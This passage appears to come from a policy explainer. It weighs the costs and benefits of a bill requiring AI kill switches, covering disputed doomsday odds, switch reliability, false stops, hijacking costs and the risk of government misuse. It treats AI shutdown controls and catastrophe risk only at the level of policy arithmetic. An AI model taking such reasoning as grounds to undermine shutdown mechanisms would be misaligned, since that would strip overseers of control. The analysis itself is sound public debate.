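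Supporters and critics disagree most about the chance of disaster. Axios reports that many have for years put the odds of an AI doomsday in double digits, though that is not a yearly figure. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe urge readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind such seemingly precise claims. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI that has no motives of its own. No test of the switch can settle a disagreement this large about the odds. A switch that works only 4% of the time breaks even if the yearly chance of disaster is 10%, but even a perfect switch loses money if the chance is 0.1%.

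The two sides also disagree about how often a switch would work, what a false stop would cost and how likely a hijacking is. Drills and simulated attacks could narrow these disputes. The hijacking dispute is partly about what to compare the bill with. CyberScoop treats the switch as a new weakness, but if companies can already turn off their hosted models, they already bear much of the $0.2 billion annual cost of hijacking. The bill's benefit would then be smaller too, because only disasters that existing switches would have missed should count.

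The calculation leaves out political misuse, which is hard to quantify. Someone who mainly fears a government silencing its critics could accept every figure in the table and still oppose giving the government a kill switch. That person might support a switch that only the company could use, or one that required a judge's approval within days.
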